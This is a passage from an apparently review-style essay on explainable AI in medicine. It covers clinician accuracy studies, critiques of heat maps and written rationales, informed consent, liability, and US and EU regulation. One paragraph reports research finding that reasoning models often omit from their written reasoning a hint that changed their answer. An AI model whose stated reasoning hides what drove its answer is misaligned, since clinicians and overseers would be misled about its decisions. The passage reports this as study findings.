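|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 11.5% | 16.1% |
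| Gain with prediction only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Gain with prediction and heat map | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
| Gain with prediction and similar images | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| Gain with prediction and written explanation | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

Summaries of the study describe these results differently. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* emphasises that bad advice did not reduce clinicians' accuracy, even with a convincing rationale. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between written explanations and the prediction alone.

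The gain in physicians' accuracy was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. The prediction alone was best only for the first diagnosis listed, and heat maps did slightly better for all three diagnoses together. The study therefore does not show that adding explanations harmed physicians' accuracy, and it gives no sign that adding written ones improved it.

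The physicians' apparent resistance to wrong advice is also weaker evidence than it looks. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points with any kind of explanation, but it was already low and had little room to fall. Each physician saw two or three images that the AI got wrong. If they did as well on these as on the rest, they would have been right about 44 times in some 380 attempts before seeing the AI's answer, or about 11 times in each of the four groups.

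The physicians also resisted good advice. With AI, they listed the right diagnosis first for about 33% of images, although the AI was right far more often. If w stayed near its unaided level of 0.12, r was only about 0.39. The right diagnosis was among their three diagnoses for about 60% of images, which suggests that many physicians kept their own first choice and added the AI's suggestion below it. This might be a sensible way to treat uncertain advice, since a doctor can order a test for the second diagnosis on the list.

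Written explanations may have helped physicians judge when their diagnoses were right. Among those who saw them, confidence was moderately correlated with accuracy (0.49), compared with almost no correlation without AI (0.08). This could benefit patients even if the explanations did not improve physicians' own diagnoses, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can ask a dermatologist.

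### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a clear overall gain from one kind of written explanation. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats:

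- a standard answer of about 60 words, with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood with a short justification for each
- a step-by-step answer of about 190 words that set out the reasoning for one diagnosis

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step answer were 12.2 points more accurate than radiologists working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the standard answer (5.0 points) and the differential diagnosis (2.5 points) were not statistically significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with the step-by-step answer than with the standard one (0.3 to 14.2).

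When the results are split by whether the AI was right, they do not support Spitzer and colleagues' view that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists judge its advice. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI.

| | Standard | Differential diagnosis | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed, right diagnosis with correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
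| Followed, right diagnosis with flawed explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed, wrong diagnosis with flawed explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses almost equally often with the standard and step-by-step answers. However, the step-by-step reasoning made them more likely to accept a right diagnosis when the explanation contained a mistake.

Part of the gain came from more accurate AI answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. If r is 0.9 and w is 0.3, that improvement alone would raise team accuracy by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 3 points of the 7.2-point advantage over the standard answer.

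Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the AI's correctness. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the standard one. But when they kept only patients for whom the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. Radiologists were then right 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step format, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 89.6% with the standard format. This comparison removed patients for whom the format could have mattered most, and the high accuracy suggests that the AI was right about most of those who remained.

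GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. The step-by-step group rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses but gave the right diagnosis in fewer than 37% of the cases GPT-4 got wrong. At 37%, the group's overall accuracy would have been about 80% (0.8 × 0.908 + 0.2 × 0.37), which would have matched GPT-4's. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis was evidently easier than finding the right one. The rejections might still have been useful in practice, because a radiologist with doubts could order another scan or ask a colleague.

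Doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one idea too early, but the AI's lists had the opposite effect. Radiologists followed the AI's first choice in 80.0% of the cases where that choice was wrong and the explanation was also flawed. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions can look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. The answer sets produced by conformal prediction could have the same effect, even though they come with a guarantee.

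### Did the explanations contain anything to check?

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they let someone verify the answer, which may also be why the step-by-step format did well. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for several years. The step-by-step answer cited the mass in her eye socket, the masses in her liver, her swollen lymph nodes and the disease in her spine, and correctly concluded that a melanoma of the eye had spread. A radiologist could check each of these findings in the description and scans.

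However, the differential diagnosis for the same woman cited the liver masses, lymph nodes and spinal disease as evidence for metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer. The facts cited for both diagnoses were true. Checking them would show whether any finding had been invented, but to tell which diagnosis was right, the radiologist had to judge whether the facts supported each one. Her long history of blindness was more helpful because it suggested that the disease had started in the eye.

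The written explanations in the skin experiments also made claims that a reader could compare with a photograph. Most of the physicians lacked the skill to do this well, as their unaided accuracy shows, and lay people knew even less. The radiologists were experts in reading scans. This gap in expertise could explain part of the difference between the two studies, since a claim that one clinician can check in seconds may be useless to another.

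Studies of dermatologists give this idea some support. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, published in 2024, tested a system that described features of a lesion in words and marked where they were. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than one without explanations, but Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant difference in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, published in 2025, found that explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 points compared with the AI alone. The gain is modest, and balanced accuracy alone cannot show whether the dermatologists caught more errors or accepted more correct outputs.

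Checkable claims could plausibly explain some of the gain in radiology, but Spitzer and colleagues' results do not establish this. If radiologists had been checking the explanations closely, they should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step answer than with the standard one. A better test would give every group the same right and wrong AI diagnoses and vary only whether the accompanying text contained facts the radiologist could look up.

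### What the explanations leave out

Critics also have technical reasons to doubt that post hoc explanations help clinicians catch errors. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues argue that such an explanation comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the black box. The approximation can be good on average but poor for the patients the black box gets wrong. Suppose the black box is wrong for 10 of 100 patients, and the simpler model matches its output for 95. If all five mismatches are among the ten errors, the explanation describes a different calculation from the black box's for half of the errors the clinician needs to catch.

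Ghassemi and colleagues made the best-known case against heat maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Their main objection is the interpretability gap, which arises because a heat map shows where the model responded but leaves the clinician to infer which feature it responded to. If she assumes it was the same feature she noticed in the highlighted area, she may feel reassured by an output she should doubt. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead of explanations of individual outputs.

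*Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, adds that some heat maps can change substantially when the image changes only slightly. Others highlight a broad region instead of the structure a dermatologist would want to examine. The results of another method depend on the baseline image the developers choose for comparison. The review concludes that nobody should treat an explanation as proof that a model is clinically reliable.

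Written reasoning may not describe the calculation that produced the output, even though it can seem to avoid these problems by stating what the important feature was. In the skin experiments, it could not have described the calculation, because the researchers' own image model chose the diagnosis and GPT-4V wrote the reasons afterward. The researchers told GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked for reasons based on the photograph, and it wrote a case for the diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. This is useful for testing how persuasive such text can be, but the text carried no information about why the image model had made a mistake.

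A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may give a more faithful account of how it reached the answer, but tests have found that this reasoning, too, often leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may behave differently, and these were not medical cases. But a referral letter that suggests pneumonia could influence a clinical system in the same way, and the system's written rationale might cite only the X-ray.

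Fok and Weld point out that a clinician can confirm a fact cited in an explanation whether or not the model used it. But to know whether the system merely repeated the suspicion in the referral letter, she needs an account of what it used. Without one, she might count the same evidence twice.

### A defence of post hoc explanations

Hatherley, whose earlier work defended interpretable models, has since defended post hoc explanations too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, which he wrote with Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring for the Hastings Center Report, replies to critics of these explanations. It accepts that they only approximate a black box's reasoning, but argues that they can still give users a functional understanding of the system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify decisions made with the AI's help.

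Functional understanding means knowing roughly how a system behaves, as a driver knows what a car's pedals do without knowing how the engine works. If a doctor learns from many approximate explanations that low oxygen readings strongly raise a patient's predicted risk, she knows to check the sensor when a prediction looks too high, even without knowing the exact calculation. But she may think she understands the system better than she does. The review of medical imaging studies describes one in which clinicians' actual understanding varied between six kinds of output and often differed from how well they thought they understood.

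The claim about team accuracy is reasonable if it means only that explanations can help. The dermatologists' 2.8-point gain is an example. But with written explanations, the lay people in Xu and colleagues' study also became more accurate, yet were worse at catching errors. A defence based on team accuracy would count their accuracy gain as a benefit, even though the explanations did not help them catch errors, which is what many people want explanations to do. Hatherley and his co-authors do not present post hoc explanations as a complete solution to the black-box problem.

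The technical objections concern whether an explanation matches the model's calculation. They do not refute this defence, because an inaccurate explanation can still prompt a useful check. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough, and the results so far give hospitals little reason to rely on post hoc explanations to catch errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from wrong outputs, and radiologists were as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it came as a standard answer.

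### Committing to a judgement first

Hospitals can also change when clinicians see the AI's output. If a doctor writes down her own estimate before she opens the software, she cannot unknowingly adjust it to match the AI's figure. If she writes 15% and the software then shows 30%, the disagreement gives her a reason to re-examine the patient. Had she seen 30% first, she might have found reasons to agree with it.

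Xu and colleagues tested this idea in both experiments. Half of the groups diagnosed each image alone, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. The other groups saw the output from the start, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. By the second diagnosis, everyone had received the same information, and accuracy was about the same in either order. The differences, about 2 points among physicians and half a point among lay people, were not statistically significant.

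The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Their main evidence is the share of participants they class as deferential, meaning those who were never right when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's output first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians with written explanations, the increase was 19.0 points. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so this increase amounts to roughly four people.

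The measure is also a poor guide to deference when the task is very hard. Suppose a physician has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image and ignores the AI completely. If the AI got two of her images wrong, she would miss both 78% of the time, and if it got three wrong, she would miss all three 69% of the time. The study would then class her as deferential as long as she got something else right. This weakens the study's finding that medical students deferred more than physicians, and that people who deferred had lower accuracy to begin with. The measure works better for lay people, because someone who was right about 70% of moles and ignored the AI would miss both images the AI got wrong only 9% of the time.

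Committing to a decision before seeing the AI's advice can help, but the better evidence for this comes from outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to replace ingredients in meals with lower-carbohydrate ones, using advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the advice, and others had to ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance (following wrong advice) more than adding explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and busy clinicians might also object to the extra step.

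There is also a case for showing the AI's suggestions early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on heart failure may dismiss a correct suggestion of a blood clot. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output can therefore lower r as well as raise w. Committing first is most likely to be worthwhile when the AI is not much more accurate than the clinician, or when following a wrong output would do serious harm.

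Xu and colleagues propose that software should respond to the clinician's diagnosis. It could give a short rationale when she and the AI agree, and show similar cases or conflicting features when they disagree. If the AI's suggestion substantially changed her assessment, the software could ask for a second human opinion. They did not test these designs. Showing more information during disagreements would direct her attention to cases where she or the AI must be wrong. It would not help with errors they share, because she would see only a short rationale for a diagnosis she already believed.

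## Reasons owed to patients and what the law requires

A doctor who acts on a correct AI output may still owe the patient reasons for it. Evidence about whether explanations help clinicians catch errors cannot settle this question, because a patient has an interest in knowing why she should have an operation even when the advice is correct.

### A recommendation to remove both breasts

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, imagine Mary, a patient with an aggressive breast cancer. An AI system that is more accurate than any human expert ranks her treatments by their likelihood of success and lists the side effects of each. It ranks surgical removal of both breasts far above chemotherapy and hormone treatment, but Mary strongly prefers hormone treatment. The system uses hundreds of facts about each patient, and not even researchers can explain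 why it ranked surgery first.

Bjerring and Busch argue that Mary's doctor has two conflicting duties. She should follow the system because it is more accurate than she is, just as a general practitioner should accept a specialist's reading of an MRI scan. But she should also treat Mary as an equal partner by sharing information and thinking the decision through with her. She can discuss side effects but cannot tell Mary why hormone treatment would probably fail. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make a properly informed decision.

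Bjerring and Busch do not claim that black boxes prevent doctors from respecting patients' values. Mary and her doctor can still reject the surgery because it conflicts with her values. They also admit that the case is extreme, since the developers of many real systems could at least make an educated guess about what drove a ranking.

Holm uses Mary's case to defend the Explanation View. He starts from evidence-based medicine, which combines research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. This approach includes shared decision-making, in which the clinician helps the patient consider the options and reach an informed preference. The system's accuracy gives the doctor good reason to believe the ranking, but Holm thinks Mary also needs to know why surgery is more likely to work.

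His argument applies only to decisions that doctor and patient share, and he accepts that validation may be enough for some other decisions, though he does not say which. Plausible examples are a box drawn around a possible polyp and a warning that prompts a doctor to re-examine a patient, since neither asks the patient to choose between treatments. His argument is therefore narrower than the Explanation View as Holm defines it, which covers every use of a black-box output in medical decisions.

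Patients also differ in how much they want to know. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that some cancer patients do not want to share in decisions. Bjerring and Busch also worry that patients will distrust advice nobody can explain, and that doctors may respond by recommending a less effective treatment they can explain. However, Blackman and Veerapen cite a study of two citizens' juries as evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones. People may answer differently when the decision concerns their own body.

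### What informed consent requires

The main reply to Holm is that consent has never required this much. Bradshaw and colleagues, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, write that patients need to know an intervention's risks and benefits but not its mechanism. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that doctors could not prescribe lithium if consent required them to explain how it works. He thinks doctors should tell patients that a system is opaque and mention any odd findings from audits. By this standard, Mary could consent to surgery once she knew its chance of success, its side effects, the alternatives, and that nobody can explain the ranking.

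Bjerring and Busch reply that ordinary medicine is less opaque than it looks. A doctor may not understand how a blood test works, but some specialist does. Even if nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can tell her patient who took part in the trials and how large the effect was. A black-box AI system might rely on a combination of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would make no sense to anyone.

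The comparison with drugs helps their case less than they suggest. The doctor's information about the drug comes from its trials, and she could give similar information about a validated system, such as the ages of the test patients and how often its predictions came true. The difference is that a drug trial gives an average result for people like the participants, so there is no further calculation about Mary to explain. The software's figures are meant to be specific to her, and nobody can describe how it calculated them.

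Blackman and Veerapen also compare black-box diagnoses with diagnoses of illnesses whose cause is unknown. They found nothing in the literature they reviewed about whether patients with such illnesses can give informed consent to treatment, and they suspect a double standard. But why a patient became ill is a different question from why the doctor thinks she has the illness. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the cause of the lung scarring is unknown, but the doctor can show the patient the scarring on a scan. With a black-box diagnosis, the doctor cannot say what in the patient's data points to the disease, even if the disease itself is well understood.

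A further test can often fill this gap. If software detects a weak heart from an ECG and an ultrasound scan confirms it, the doctor can give the scan as her reason. In passages of *Black-Box Assisted Medical Decisions* (2023) that Blackman and Veerapen quote, the philosopher Berman Chan argues that explaining an upsetting diagnosis gives the patient some dignity and makes denial less likely. The scan would also meet much of this concern. Mary's case is harder because no test can show beforehand which treatment will work.

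### The reason for the output and the reason for the decision

Mary might ask why the software ranked surgery first, or why she should have surgery. The answer to the second question depends partly on her values. Holm describes a patient, Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity central to her life, or because of her religious beliefs.

Suppose the software gives surgery a 90% chance of success and hormone treatment a 70% chance. Let successful treatment be worth 100 to Mary, and let c be what losing both breasts would cost her on the same scale, whether or not the treatment works. Leaving other side effects aside, surgery is better for her if

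0.9 × 100 − c > 0.7 × 100

which means that c must be less than 20. Only Mary can judge how large c is, and no explanation of the software's calculation would help her do so. Her doctor could still give a complete reason for the decision, such as that surgery is 20 percentage points more likely to work and Mary would rather lose her breasts than take the extra risk. Blackman and Veerapen are right that a doctor can justify a treatment plan that draws on a black box.

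An explanation could still change the figures in the calculation. Suppose half the women in the training data who had hormone treatment stopped taking their tablets early. The treatment worked for 50% of those who stopped and 90% of those who finished, which gives the average of 70%. If Mary is determined to finish, and the women who finished were otherwise similar to those who stopped, her chance of success is closer to 90%, and surgery has no advantage for her.

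Consent may require telling a patient only the risks and benefits, but they have to be the risks and benefits for that patient. Mary's doctor therefore needs to know what assumptions the 70% figure is based on. She might learn this from an explanation of the output, a good description of the training data, or a published trial of the hormone treatment. The duty to inform Mary does not always require an explanation of the software's calculation, but it does require more than a success rate and a list of side effects.

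### Questions that explanation methods leave unanswered

Ploug and Holm argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that current explanation methods often fail to tell patients what they want to know. (This is Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who defends the Explanation View.) They think a good explanation gives the person asking the particular knowledge they lack. If a heavy smoker asks why he has lung cancer, his smoking is a good answer, even though a biologist could say more about mutations in his cells.

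A patient facing a major decision may want to know how certain her diagnosis is. To answer her, the doctor would have to explain how accurate the system is and why he chose to follow it. Another patient may be surprised by her diagnosis because a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different one. She needs to know why the neighbour's diagnosis does not fit her. A list of weighted factors shows what counted towards the system's answer, but it usually doesn't show why the neighbour's diagnosis scored lower.

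A suspicious patient might ask who built the system, whether the company has a conflict of interest, or whether the system is less accurate for people of her ethnicity. She needs information about how the system was developed and tested, because even a complete list of the factors behind her own result would not answer these questions.

LIME and the weighted factors that Brown and colleagues tested both explain outputs for single patients. The counterfactuals in the same study partly answered "why not?" questions by showing what would have changed the result. Ploug and Holm therefore go too far when they say that most current methods explain how a system works in general and not why it gave a particular output. But they are right that many of a patient's questions concern the doctor's reasoning or the system's history.

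A patient who thinks the result is wrong needs a way to contest it. Ploug and Holm think explanations will rarely affect her grounds for doing so, but one of their examples shows how an explanation can. In it, a patient learns that a certain test result is important to the system's diagnosis, and she knows she never had the test. This gives her a specific objection that the doctor can investigate.

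She then needs someone with the authority to reconsider the decision. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients should sometimes have a right to a second opinion. That opinion would be useful only if it came from a doctor who did more than run the same software again.

Being able to contest a result matters even more when the patient has no say in the decision, as when a hospital uses predicted survival to allocate intensive care beds. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that organisations should have to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Da Silva replies that the public is owed good reasons for using a tool and a chance to challenge decisions, and that neither requires an explanation of each output. He relies on a well-known standard for rationing healthcare, which requires decisions to be public, to rest on reasons that those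 affected can be expected to accept, and to be open to appeal, with regulation to enforce these conditions.

Da Silva's reply works better for the choice of a tool than for an individual refusal. A hospital could publish its rule for allocating beds and the evidence that its software predicts survival well. But a disabled patient who was refused a bed might suspect that her disability had lowered her score, and an appeal panel that saw only the score could not tell whether it had. The panel could rerun the software without the disability in her record and see whether the score changed. That would explain her result only in a limited way, but it might be all she needs for her appeal.

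### Can a clinician answer for an output she could not assess?

Some legal scholars think that a doctor who relied on black-box software would have no defence in court. In one group's hypothetical lawsuit, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, the doctor says that it was reasonable to follow the software, and the patient's lawyer replies that the injury proves otherwise. The doctor cannot point to any reasoning that supports the software's advice. If she had rejected the advice and the patient had come to harm, she could not have said what was wrong with it.

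The lawyer's reply is weak, because a reasonable decision can still have a bad outcome. Blackman and Veerapen quote other scholars who say that courts should ask whether the doctor acted with reasonable skill and care, not whether she understood how the device worked.

On this standard, the clinician can answer for what she was able to find out. She could have checked that the data were correct, compared the output with her own examination, and asked whether anyone had tested the system on patients like hers. Da Silva thinks clinicians should be liable for using a tool on groups it hasn't been validated for, even if nobody can explain why it fails for them. He also cites a proposal to require healthcare providers to assess a developer's quality and make sure that external validation has been done.

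Hacker and colleagues, also quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, argue that a doctor who follows a wrong prediction is negligent only if the reasons for departing from it were obvious enough to a professional. If the ward patient's 30% prediction depended on an oxygen reading from a sensor that the doctor had seen slip off his finger, she should have questioned it. But she could hardly be blamed for missing an error in how software interpreted an ECG pattern that no cardiologist can read. An explanation could therefore help her defence, but it could also increase her liability by showing her that the prediction relied on the faulty reading.

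A doctor who overrides an output needs her own grounds, such as an examination finding that the system did not have. She does not need such grounds if the patient simply makes a different choice. If Mary understands the figures and chooses hormone treatment, her doctor can accept the software's prediction and still give her that treatment. The doctor would have to record what she told Mary and why Mary chose the treatment, but she would not have to prove the software wrong.

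This leaves cases in which the doctor has no evidence of her own and no time to get any. She can take responsibility for relying on the system, but not for the content of its output. Holm argues that clinicians' responsibility for the evidence they use is a reason to give them explanations. That is fair if they could assess an explanation. Otherwise, it makes more sense to hold the hospital responsible for choosing the tool and the developer responsible for any defect. Some scholars in Blackman and Veerapen's review think courts would need the training data, validation results and regulatory records to identify a defect, which is much more than an explanation of one output.

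Fear of liability could also change what doctors do. Amann and colleagues worry that doctors will follow a black box dogmatically to avoid being questioned. This would undermine the argument that a black box is only one opinion among several, since doctors would no longer feel free to disagree with it.

### The United States

American law gives weight to whether a clinician can review the basis of an output, but mainly to decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) traces the current rule to section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016. It excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) sets out four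 conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
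- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

Software that analyses colonoscopy video, chest X-rays or ECGs fails the condition about images and signals, so even a perfect explanation would not exempt it. The condition about independent review matters mainly for software that works from the patient's chart, such as the tool that estimated the man on the ward had a 30% risk of dying.

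The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. Guidance describes how the agency interprets the law and does not bind companies. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and explain in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm.

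These items would help a doctor decide whether a tool suits her patient, but they describe the system in general. A company could provide all of them for a neural network that reads thousands of chart entries, and the doctor would still not know why the man's risk was 30%. It would be hard to say that she could independently review the basis for that number.

She also needs enough time for the review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats time-critical use as a reason to doubt that independent review is possible. The agency previously considered it under the condition about recommendations, and still has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. A sepsis alert would probably count as time-critical. Mary's ranking might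 not, because she could have days to decide, but it would still fail the test if nobody could review why surgery came first.

The FDA previously allowed excluded software to offer only a list of treatment options. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that under the 2026 guidance, the agency will no longer enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, as long as it meets the other conditions. A clinician who gets only one recommendation has nothing to compare it with, so being able to review its basis becomes more important.

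Software that fails the test does not have to provide explanations for its outputs. The FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the documents that developers should submit so that the agency can evaluate the software's safety and effectiveness. A company can therefore sell a black box in the United States if it satisfies the FDA on both, which is close to Holm's Validation View. Satisfying the FDA does not always require an outcome trial. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and some low-risk devices need no premarket submission.

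The test also gives Mary no right to an explanation. It determines how the FDA regulates a product, and Covington notes that the guidance covers only software for health professionals. What her doctor must tell her depends mainly on the consent law of the state where she is treated.

### The European Union

European law comes closer to giving patients a right to reasons. Ploug and Holm cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Blackman and Veerapen report that the clearest wording for such a right is in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding.

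The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires free and informed consent in medicine. Some legal scholars conclude that doctors may use AI only if they first tell patients about its essential functions in understandable terms. Blackman and Veerapen think European rights rule out black-box systems that decide alone, but not those that advise a clinician. They consider it unsettled whether a general description of a system's inputs, performance and training data would be enough.

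The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on the developers and users of high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this category.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developers' instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that the Act does not ban every system that cannot provide such information. A doctor could also interpret a well-calibrated estimate of 30% correctly without knowing why this man received that figure.

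Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to overreliance, interpret their outputs correctly and decide to disregard or override them. This protects a doctor's freedom to disagree with the software but does not give her evidence that it is wrong, so she may lack a good reason to override it.

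These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, including medical devices.

Article 86 gives people a direct right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must tell them what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This explanation concerns the decision more than the system's output, so a hospital could probably comply without describing the model's calculation.

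But Article 86 applies only to systems with high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and medical devices are high-risk under a separate provision. The list includes software that triages patients in emergency care and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A patient whom triage software placed at the back of the queue could invoke Article 86. Mary could not use Article 86 to find out why the software in her case ranked surgery first, so she would have to rely on her right to informed consent.
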